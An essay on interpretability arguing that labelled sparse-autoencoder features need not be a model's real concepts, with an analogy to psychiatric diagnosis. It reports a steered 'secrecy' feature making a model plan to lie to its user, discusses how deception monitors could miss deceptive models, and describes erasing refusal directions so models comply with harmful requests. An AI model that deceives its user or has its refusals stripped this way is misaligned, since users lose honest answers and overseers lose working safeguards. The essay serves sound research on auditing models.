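# Treating Named Features as a Model's Real Concepts: The Risk of Reification

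## What a named feature is and what it means to reify one

A named feature is a pattern in a neural network's internal activity that people have labelled with a short description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception". Named features come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from the computation inside it. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers use the names to search through millions of patterns, and some hope to use them to check whether a model is safe.

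Someone who sees a pattern labeled "deception" may conclude that the model has a concept of deception, that it uses this pattern when it deceives, and that the pattern would be active whenever it did so. Each conclusion needs a different kind of evidence, and the usual way of naming features provides little of it. Philosophers use the word "reification" for treating a category made for description as a thing that exists on its own. Psychiatry has long faced this problem, because most of its diagnoses group people by symptoms whose cause nobody knows.

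### Activations, directions and probes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, revises the list layer by layer, and turns it into a prediction of the next token. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. In the transformer, the design behind today's main assistants, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this total as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information.

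A single number in the list often has no clear meaning, because it may be high for several unrelated topics. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list. To measure a direction's strength at a token, they multiply each activation by the matching number in the pattern and add up the results. With the activations (2, 1, 0) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the strength is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. Real lists have thousands of numbers, and directions that are nearly at right angles barely interfere with one another, so a model could in principle keep many more directions than it has numbers. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, however. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

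One way to find a direction is to start with a concept, such as honesty, that will give the direction its name. A researcher collects statements that people have already sorted into honest and dishonest, records the model's activations on each, and fits a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups. The simplest probe is the average of the activations on one group minus the average on the other.

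### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, works in the opposite order. Without first sorting any examples, researchers train a second network to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, which the network learns during training. They then try to work out what the directions relate to.

The best-known case is now history, but it still shows the method clearly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. Writing x for the activations at one token, the SAE approximates them as

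x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

where each d is a direction, each f(x) is a number that gives its strength at that token, and b is a constant. The strength comes from a weighted sum of the activations, with anything below zero set to zero. A feature "fires" when its strength is above zero. Training penalises two things at once, the error of the approximation and the total strength of the features in use. The second penalty pushes most strengths to exactly zero, which is what "sparse" refers to.

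Templeton and colleagues trained three versions, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on each token. The approximation accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features left up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest version never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

Once researchers have found a direction, they can also change its strength, which they call steering. Templeton and colleagues fixed one feature's strength at a chosen value, left everything else as it was (including the part the SAE had failed to capture), and let the model continue running. They typically had to set the feature above its maximum strength on ordinary text to get an interesting effect. At around a hundred times that maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

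The word "feature" causes confusion because researchers use it for different things. Templeton and colleagues use it for the meaningful concepts that a network supposedly represents, and a few paragraphs later for the units of the SAE, whatever those turn out to be. Barez and colleagues require a feature to both predict a concept's presence and have a causal bearing on it, so their definition assumes what research would need to show. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what interpretability evidence can support, call any subspace of the activations a feature and leave its meaning as an open empirical question. That neutral usage is safer, so here a feature is one direction on an SAE's learned list, with nothing assumed about its meaning.

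### How a feature gets its name

A language model usually writes the label. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which an explainer model labels a feature found in a subject model and an evaluator model scores the label.

1. Run a large body of text through the subject model and keep the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. Common versions of the procedure keep the top five, ten or twenty.
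2. Show those passages to the explainer, with the tokens marked where the feature fired, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the evaluator the description and a fresh mixture of passages, some on which the feature fires and some chosen at random. For each one the evaluator judges whether the description fits.

The last step produces a detection score, which averages the share of firing passages that the evaluator matched to the label and the share of random passages that it rejected. If the evaluator matches 90 of 100 firing passages and rejects 95 of 100 random ones, the score is 0.925. Guessing would give about 0.5. Boggust and colleagues point out that a label that is slightly too broad also does well on such tests, because it still covers everything the feature fires on.

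One variant, "fuzzing", requires the description to fit the specific tokens that activate the feature. Another, "clarity", reverses the test by having the evaluator write new text from the label. The score depends on whether the feature fires more on that text than on random text. Labels range from short to rambling. Boggust and colleagues quote one that uses seventeen words about years, times and numeric references for a feature they could describe as firing on the string "54".

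Templeton and colleagues did much of this for feature number 31,164,353 in their largest SAE. Before it had a name, the feature was a direction and an activation value that varied from token to token. They ranked passages from public web and text collections by that value and read the top twenty. The published examples all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and they named the feature after it.

They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, use a rubric to rate how well the text matched the proposed description in about 1,000 of the feature's firings. The text matched very well when the feature fired strongly. Weaker firings also occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues suggest that firing strength might reflect the model's confidence, that the SAE might have separated neighbouring features badly, or that the label might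 be slightly wrong in a way that shows only when the firing is weak, but they do not settle which explanation is right.

All of that concerns whether the bridge is present when the feature fires. The researchers had more difficulty measuring whether the feature fires when the bridge is present, partly because an unbiased sample of text about a concept is hard to produce. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several other languages. The feature fired strongly on every one and, on average, more strongly than any other feature.

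Finally they steered. With the feature held at ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

This is about as strong as the evidence for a label gets, and Templeton and colleagues picked the example partly because its meaning was easy to check. They describe automatically written labels as a helpful kind of "variable name". Naming a variable "total" makes code easier to read, but the program runs the same way under any other name, and the variable may not hold a total.

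### Three claims under one label

A person who says "this is the deception feature" may mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation claim | The feature fires on text that people would describe with the word "deception" | Fresh text with and without deception, and a count of how often the firing matches the label |
| Use claim | The model's computation uses the feature in the role that "deception" names | Interventions, above all removing the feature at its ordinary strength, to see whether deceptive output changes and other output does not |
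| Kind claim | The label picks out one unified thing in the model, so that findings carry over to new cases and silence means absence | Tests in unfamiliar settings, known cases of deception where the feature ought to fire, and a search for other parts of the model that do the same work |

The labelling procedure tests only the activation claim. The explainer receives only texts on which the feature fired, and the detection score measures only how well the resulting description predicts where else the feature fires. Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that the evidence behind automatic labels in general separates contexts where a feature fires from those where it does not, but does not confirm any causal role. Some evaluations add a "faithfulness" score, which checks the label against text that the model produces under steering. This score tests the feature's effects, in a separate experiment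 from the one that produced the label.

Strong firing was a poor sign of use in the one place where Templeton and colleagues compared the two closely. They gave the model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and removed features one at a time to measure how much the correct answer, Sacramento, depended on each. The features that mattered most had sensible labels, among them Kobe Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers. But California ranked only 97th by strength of firing, and the Lakers 70th. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between how strongly a feature fired and how much its removal mattered was about 0.12. Templeton and colleagues call the basketball example somewhat cherry-picked, so the exact figure should not carry much weight, but it does show that a feature can fire strongly on a topic while contributing little to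 the answer. They also note that a feature could in principle respond to something consistently and "have no function".

Joshi and colleagues explain why using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of questions by the evidence they require. The lowest questions are about association, such as whether certain activations go together with refusals. The next are about intervention, such as whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The highest are counterfactual questions about a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular prompt if the activations had been different. Evidence for a lower question does not answer a higher one. For example, activations may predict refusal very accurately without causing it, because some earlier computation affects both.

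Steering is an intervention, so it bears on whether the model uses a feature, but less than it seems to. The Golden Gate experiment set the feature to a strength it never reached in the data. Joshi and colleagues call a direction that can change the output a "control handle", and it may combine several concepts or work by a route the model does not normally take. To show that the model uses the feature, one would also want to see what the model can no longer do when the feature is removed.

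The kind claim is the hardest to support. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest of the three SAEs became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The model stayed the same, and only the number of features, which the researchers chose, had changed. It is hard to say which of the eleven would be the model's concept of San Francisco. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds? (2026)* similarly reports that SAEs break up curved structures in the activations into many small, partly redundant features. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that finding a unit for a human concept and finding a concept for a given unit are different tasks whose answers need not agree. What would count as a unified thing is a question for theories of natural kinds, meaning groupings that reflect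 how the world is organised and not only how people sort it.

### Reification, reliability and validity

John Stuart Mill described the habit behind reification in the nineteenth century. He wrote that people have always been inclined to believe that "whatever receives a name must be an entity or being", with an existence of its own. When they could find no such entity, they supposed that it was too mysterious for the senses, rather than concluding that it did not exist.

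In interpretability, reification means moving from the activation claim to the use claim or the kind claim without evidence for the larger claim. The inference is faulty even if the conclusion is true. A feature labeled "deception" might do what its name suggests, and someone who had tested that would not be reifying it.

Ordinary research language makes it easy to reify features. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Much of the problem came from verbs such as "encodes", which may suggest a causal role where the experiment had found only a correlation. The count depends on how one reads such verbs, and Joshi and colleagues blame the young field's vocabulary more than its findings.

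Psychiatry distinguishes reliability, the degree to which different raters or repeated measurements agree, from validity, the degree to which a category or measure captures what it is said to capture. Psychiatrists have no single agreed definition of validity for a diagnosis, but *A Critical Overview of the Validity of the Current Concept*, a review of bipolar disorder, takes it to mean that the disorder exists in nature and not only by convention. Poor reliability limits validity, as *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* puts it in a review of psychiatric classification, but high reliability does not establish validity. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* makes the same point about clinicians, who may agree on who meets the criteria for a diagnosis without there being a real disorder behind it.

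A feature label would be reliable if two explainers wrote much the same label, or if two evaluators gave it much the same score. A high detection score is also evidence that the label is valid as a description of when the feature fires, but it is not evidence that the label is valid as the name of a mechanism.

### What an auditor might conclude

The difference matters most when people want to use labels to judge safety. Templeton and colleagues hoped that features might one day reliably show whether a model was lying. They found features with labels such as "treacherous turns", "biding time / hiding strength" and "secrecy or discreetness", and steering with the last one made the model plan to lie to a user. They also warned against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

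The texts behind the labels support this warning. The top passages for "treacherous turns" include complaints about companies that win over customers and then introduce advertising, and those for "biding time" include lines of dialogue about revenge. These passages describe people behaving deceitfully, and the text used to train the SAEs contained no conversations in the format the assistant uses. A model summarising a spy novel could activate such a feature while being honest with its user. Barez and colleagues therefore say that when a probe indicates deception, researchers still need targeted interventions to check for a false alarm.

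A feature that fails to fire is more dangerous than a false alarm, which at least prompts someone to look. An auditor may record the lack of firing as a clean result, and that reading depends on the kind claim. SAE features have known gaps. In absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some of its own cases because a more specific feature fires instead. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short" because a feature for that one word does. Other concepts have no feature at all. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. If an auditor's only evidence is that a "deception" feature didn't fire, the model may be honest, or it may be dishonest in a way the feature misses.

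## What would make a feature a real concept of the model

An inactive "deception" feature is evidence of honesty only if deception is one thing inside the model and the feature tracks it. Whether that could be true depends on what counts as one thing. Philosophers have worked out several answers for chemical elements, species and diseases, and a feature would have to meet a different standard under each.

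### Accounts of kinds

On the oldest account, the members of a kind share an essence, a property that only they have and that explains how they behave. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and gold's chemistry follows from that number. If deception had an essence in a language model, one direction would be active whenever the model deceived and at no other time, and it would explain the deceptive behaviour. Psychiatry began with the hope of finding such essences. *Clusters, lines and webs—so does my patient have psychosis?* (Kovacs, Hill and colleagues, 2022) describes how Karl Kahlbaum and Emil Kraepelin, who had no brain lesions to point to, postulated entities that would capture the essence of each condition.

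Few categories in biology meet this standard. No single property makes a bird a robin, yet what zoologists learn from some robins holds for most others. The philosopher Richard Boyd explained this by treating such a kind as a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together, as common descent and interbreeding do in a species. Philosophers of psychiatry have extended the idea to mental disorders, whose symptoms may persist as a group because they reinforce one another. Deception could be a kind in this sense without having a direction of its own. Several directions might be involved, in different combinations from case to case, as long as something in the model explained why they went together. Without such an explanation, there is little reason to expect that a finding about one deceptive answer will hold for the next.

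People draw the boundary of a practical kind where they find it useful. Doctors diagnose high blood pressure above a chosen threshold, although the risk rises gradually on both sides of it. A feature would qualify as a practical kind if it did some stated job better than the alternatives, such as picking out suspicious answers for a person to review. Doing that job well would be no evidence that it could do a different one.

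Money and marriage are socially constructed kinds, which exist because people treat certain things in a certain way. "Refusal" is partly socially constructed too, since developers train models to decline the requests that company policy rules out. "Deception" may be a single category only because English uses one word for bluffing at poker, undercover police work and accounting fraud. A model might handle these three by unrelated mechanisms, and a feature could then closely match how people use the word without matching any single mechanism.

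Features need not all be of the same type. Kovacs and colleagues report a scheme by the psychologist Nick Haslam that also includes categories with sharp edges, categories with fuzzy edges, and "non-kinds", which are positions along several scales. Haslam finds psychiatric examples of each, and features look just as mixed. A feature that fires on the string "54" has a sharp edge, while the Golden Gate Bridge feature has no clear edge, since it also fires more weakly on other bridges and monuments.

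The test for a real concept can be more or less strict. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a pattern as real if a description that uses it is shorter than a list of every data point. Many features would probably pass, since an SAE learns to redescribe thousands of numbers with a few hundred features, but a pattern can be real in this sense and play no part in producing the next word. The psychiatrists Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky set a stricter standard for accepting a syndrome as valid. They required a "zone of rarity", with few cases lying between the syndrome and its neighbours, and a defining characteristic beyond the symptoms. The texts on which a feature fires are like its symptoms, so to meet the second requirement researchers would have to look at what the feature does.

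### Freiesleben's two conditions

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, turns that demand into a definition. He starts from what concepts do rather than what they are: they apply to some objects and not to others, and they let whoever has them perform certain tasks. On his definition, a part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions.

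1. Coactivation: the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
2. Functional role: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role that the concept plays in the model's prediction.

For Freiesleben, a part of a network represents addition, for example, if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve addition problems without it. The first condition corresponds to the activation claim and the second to the use claim. The part may be a single variable or a combination of several, so a direction can count as a part. Freiesleben uses "represents" in the same sense as when we say that the letter m in Newton's law represents mass, which involves no claim about minds.

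Freiesleben applied the conditions to studies of image classifiers, where researchers had matched single units with concepts such as "airplane". They scored each match by the overlap between the region where the unit was active and the region people had outlined. The best examples overlapped by about 30%, and an overlap of 4% was enough to count as a match. One network had 37 "airplane" units. When researchers removed units, accuracy on the matching class fell by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. The first condition held weakly and the second hardly at all. Those were single units in older vision networks, so the result doesn't transfer directly to directions in language models, but it does show that a plausible name can have little evidence behind it.

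An ability lost in the removal test may be a sign of general damage to the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that networks often spread a concept over many units and use each unit for several concepts, so removing one unit disturbs how the rest work together. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) therefore also requires that removing one concept leave the others intact.

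"Plural noun" is among the easiest concepts to test, because instances are easy to collect and grammar gives it a definite role, such as making "are" more likely than "is". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit of about a hundred neurons was enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Neurons are the units inside a model's own layers that each produce one number. Even features for this concept can be mislabelled. In an informal look at small language models, some SAE features carried noun number within one grammatical circuit but seemed to have a narrower meaning in the passages where they fired most strongly. The usual labelling procedure uses only those passages, so it would have given these features names too narrow for their role in the circuit.

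For "deception", the word "instances" could mean either lies that the model reads about or answers in which it misleads its own user, and the concept has a different role in each. Suppose that removing a feature left a model unable to follow the plot of a spy novel. The feature would meet both of Freiesleben's conditions for deception as a subject the model reads about, but an auditor would still not know whether the model needs that feature to lie. The conditions have a definite meaning only once someone has specified which task the concept is supposed to serve.

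Refusal is easier to handle, because it is something the model itself does and researchers can count how often it happens.

### Refusal as one direction or many

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. To find each model's direction, they averaged its activations on harmful requests and subtracted the average on harmless ones. They could then erase the direction from the activations x with the formula

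x′ = x − (x · r)r

where r is the direction, scaled to length one, and x · r is its strength. With the activations (2, 1, 0) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the strength is 2, so the formula subtracts (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), whose strength along the direction is zero. Erasing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) supports the causal part of this. In eight models, extra text at the end of a prompt raised the refusal rate, and pushing the activations back along the refusal direction undid between 41% and 92% of the rise, depending on the model. Pushes of the same size in random directions changed the rate by at most two percentage points. Each push was one and a half times an average shift measured in the model itself, so the result is better evidence about ordinary operation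 than the Golden Gate experiment was.

Subtracting one average from another always returns exactly one direction, so finding a single refusal direction this way doesn't show that refusal is a kind with an essence. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started from two requirements for a refusal direction. Adding more of it should steadily raise the chance of refusal, and erasing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for directions that met both requirements, and found whole regions of them. These regions are cones, meaning that if b₁ and b₂ are two of the basic directions, any mixture of them with positive weights, such as b₁ + b₂ or 3b₁ + b₂, also controls refusal. They also found directions that work independently,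 so that intervening on one leaves the other's effect unchanged. Being at right angles doesn't guarantee this, because later layers can mix the two.

The averaged direction also contained more than refusal. Erasing it from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, from 61.1 to 52.8. Erasing the direction that Wollschläger and colleagues had found by search lowered it only to 56.7. By the standard that removing one concept should leave others intact, neither direction isolates refusal, and the better-known averaged direction does worse than the other.

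Harmfulness may be part of the mixture, because the requests used to compute the averaged direction differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for the two, harmfulness at the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, suppress the refusal but not the sign of harmfulness.

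In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) widened the question to other reasons for refusing, such as a request that lacks needed information or one that assumes the model has a body. They computed eleven directions from eleven sets of prompts. The similarity between two directions was usually 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet all eleven had much the same effect on whether the model refused. In Gemma 2 9B, each direction, at the strength they chose, made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse, with one producing remarks about not being human, another short expressions of confusion, and another moral disapproval.

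Erasing directions gave a less uniform result. In Gemma, erasing any one of the eleven turned at most 14% of the refusals into answers, while erasing a single direction computed from a mixture of all eleven prompt sets turned 81%. In Qwen-7B-Chat, an older open model from Alibaba, erasing just one of the eleven turned 73.5%. Joad and colleagues also looked at SAE features and found a small core that most types of refusal share and a long tail of features tied to one style or subject. Several of the shared features were described as being about harm with one dataset and about the model's limited abilities with another. All three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about larger ones.

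The essence account fits refusal poorly because too many different directions can produce it. Refusal fits much better as a practical kind, since an engineer who wants to control it can do so, and it hardly matters which direction in the cone they use. Boyd's account seems to fit the whole picture best, with the shared core as the obvious candidate for the mechanism that holds the cluster together. That is still a hypothesis, since nobody in these papers has shown why the core exists. Refusal turned out to be this complex even though researchers can measure it by counting. Deception is a harder concept, and someone with a direction for it usually has much less data on when the model deceives.

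### Why a complete list of features could still miss something

Some interpretability researchers have proposed certifying a model by finding all its features and checking that none is dangerous. In 2024 a researcher who worked on SAEs argued that this plan depends on three premises, more than its supporters usually admit.

1. The weak linear representation hypothesis: networks represent many things as directions.
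2. The strong linear representation hypothesis: networks represent everything that matters to their computation as directions.
3. One meaning per feature: each direction stands for a single thing that a person can understand by looking at that direction alone.

The second and third premises together imply that a long enough list of features completely describes the model, so checking the list would amount to checking the model. SAEs provide good evidence for the first premise, but they don't establish the second, however many features people find, because finding many things of one type doesn't show that there are no other types.

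The third premise depends on what counts as a single meaning, which is hard to define. "Dog" may be one concept or a group of breeds. Suppose a model handles coloured shapes by combining three directions for colours with three for shapes. An SAE with room for more directions may instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". All nine would have excellent labels, but none would be a part that the model uses. Given enough room, an SAE could learn one feature for every passage in its data. The premise also leaves out parts that are useful to the model but correspond to nothing in the text. For example, a network might contain something like a programmer's loop counter, which tracks how many times a step has run. Its job would be simple, but anyone who tried to name it from the texts on which it fired would probably fail.

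The argument against the second premise draws on Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it is merely disposed to behave in the right way. A chess player may have an inner picture of the board, but something must then use that picture to choose a move. If that required another picture, the explanation would never end, so at some point the player must act in accordance with a rule that the player does not explicitly represent.

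AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep came out better for A. The program will contain a record of the decision but may not store the reason anywhere. Similarly, a refusal direction could be a record of a model's decision to refuse, with the reasons spread over earlier computation. A model might also mislead users without having any feature for deception, through the combined effect of many small dispositions, such as agreeing too readily and leaving out bad news, that would each pass inspection.

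Nobody has found a tree search like AlphaZero's inside a language model, so the example shows only that a capable system can have tacit reasons, not how much of a language model works that way. Tacit dispositions might also leave traces that a probe could detect. Still, anyone who offers a guarantee has to rule out cases like AlphaZero's, and listing more features doesn't do that.

If erasing a feature at its ordinary strength stops a model from lying in some test, that result requires neither the strong hypothesis nor one meaning per feature. Investigators can therefore use single findings like this to learn what went wrong in a particular incident, but an inspector needs all three premises to claim that nothing else is there.

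Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete description of models in terms of interpretable parts, but now favours work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. His reasons are mostly practical, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened, so the change is not a judgement on the argument.

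### The case that models do have real concepts

Realists about features can argue from the structure of the world. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that physical systems favour certain summaries. To predict what a gas will do, one needs its temperature and pressure and almost nothing about single molecules, so any capable learner should end up with something like temperature. The platonic representation hypothesis, from 2024, adds that as AI models improve, their representations grow more alike, even between image and text models, because they are all modelling the same reality. If this is right, people and models might share many concepts because those concepts summarise the world well, and human words would be a reasonable guide to a model's parts.

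The evidence for convergence comes mostly from comparing which inputs two models treat as similar. Such comparisons don't show that a particular direction means the same thing as a particular word. Freiesleben also discusses contrary evidence. Image classifiers rely partly on textures that people do not use but that reliably predict the right answer on new images, so a learner can find real structure in the world that human concepts leave out. Deception is a doubtful candidate for a natural abstraction in any case. It depends on what a speaker believes, what the speaker says and what a listener is meant to conclude, and nobody has shown that this combination summarises the world in the way temperature does.

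A second argument starts from individual features. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, hold that the Golden Gate Bridge feature functions much as a human concept does. They rely on the firing and steering results of Templeton and colleagues, and add that concepts must allow for mistakes. If training selected an internal state because it represented the bridge, then representing the bridge is its function, and firing on another bridge is an error. This would give researchers grounds for attributing a stray firing to a mistake by the model rather than to an inaccurate label.

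The firing results are strong evidence for the activation claim. But steering a feature far beyond its normal range does not establish Beckmann and Queloz's conclusion that the model "actively exploits" it. The point about function also requires evidence that the model's training selected the feature's direction in particular. That training selected the model's weights, but the direction came from a second network that researchers trained afterwards.

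Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a more selective realism. They report that models have a privileged set of representations available for verbal report and flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If a feature belonged to that set, that would be a good reason to call it the model's own concept, but this criterion would help less with deception that arose from the automatic processing.

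The boldest realist claim concerns neurons. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and the standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, argues that this was a misreading. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to find the original evidence, an image model in which a car feature appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. He now says that no later part of the network reads that combination, so it was never a hiding place for cars. (The correction turns on the use claim. The pattern was there, and the role that researchers had given it was not.)

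He also retrained the old image model with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. For Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In 2023, an automated project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The large change since then is due partly to better tools and partly to newer models.

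Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence. Whether that is one job or two depends on whether a kind needs only a shared history or must also support prediction. The three responses share a history, but nobody who knew only about "iy" could have predicted "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how one counts weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and he treats it as a rough indication.

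His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) provide firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among one class of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. An AI could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some really do have several. They define a role by the other parts of the network that drive the neuron and use its output, so their descriptions are closer to the use claim than a typical SAE label is.

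Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applying the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. An explanation of a single word from a large model may therefore have several hundred thousand parts, even if each part is clear. These results don't refute the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test next.

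Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached similar conclusions at Anthropic by looking at what neurons contribute to the output, and they checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts did depend on many neurons, but generally on ones whose concepts had something to do with the fact. (A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tries neurons out on safety tasks.)

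### Legible parts and the case of deception

If Cammarata were right about every neuron in a model, the third premise of the cataloguing plan would be much better supported. Researchers could stop worrying that the parts they list are artifacts of the SAE, a worry that arises because SAE lists change from one training run to another. Whether "deception" names a real kind would still be an open question.

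In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Shone and Dunlap's neurons promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. The neuron's effect is easy to understand, but it is no more a concept of the apostle than of the software. A neuron that helped a model deceive might be just as easy to understand and just as unspecific. For example, it might respond to a gap between what one person knows and what another has been told, which a model also needs to track for detective stories and for teaching.

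Legible explanations can also mislead without a proper comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Tigges and colleagues partly guard against this by comparing neurons with random directions. Connections between legible parts can mislead too. Turner, Wu and Batson, who still hold the superposition view, note in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the connected features never fired together. Someone who inferred the features' roles from these connections would include roles they never play.

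The kind claim is largely about new cases. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would hold on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns a model first encounters in the prompt. A description that predicts when a neuron fires on ordinary text may fail on these inputs, and deliberate deception of a user is likely to be rare in ordinary text too.

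The finding about facts suggests a better method. Shone and Dunlap started from a fact the model knew and traced which neurons that knowledge depended on. A researcher could do the same with confirmed cases of a model misleading its user, drawn from situations as different as a sales negotiation and a report on its own work, and check whether the same group of neurons recurred. If deception depended on the same group each time, and there were some explanation of why training had formed that group, deception would be a kind in Boyd's sense. If the group differed between situations, a monitor built on one situation would miss deception in the next, even if every neuron's description were accurate.

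## How psychiatric diagnoses came to be treated as real diseases

Psychiatrists have spent half a century looking for mechanisms that would explain why certain symptoms occur together, a search like the one just proposed for deception. For most diagnoses they have not found any. Doctors, insurers and researchers nevertheless came to treat the diagnoses as diseases that a patient either has or does not have, though few of them defended this as a theory. The habit grew out of a sensible solution to a practical problem, because psychiatrists could not agree on which diagnosis a patient should get.

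### Explicit criteria as a cure for disagreement

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's list of mental disorders. Its first two editions were short books, meant largely for health statistics, and gave little guidance on how to reach a diagnosis. The second edition defined one kind of depression as an "excessive" reaction to an inner conflict or to an event such as a loss. In *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology*, Nesse and Stein (2012) imagine two psychiatrists who disagree, with equal confidence, about whether depression after losing a favourite cat is excessive.

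Disagreement of this sort could distort the picture of a whole country's health. In the 1970s schizophrenia appeared to be about twice as common in the United States as in Britain. The cause turned out to be a difference in habits, as Hyman (2010), in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, explains: American psychiatrists used the diagnosis for short illnesses as well as chronic ones, and British psychiatrists did not. The difference mattered for treatment, because lithium works for bipolar disorder but not for schizophrenia, so a patient with the wrong diagnosis might never get to try it. (Steven Hyman, a neurobiologist, directed the US National Institute of Mental Health, or NIMH, from 1996 to 2001, and much of his account comes from what he saw there.)

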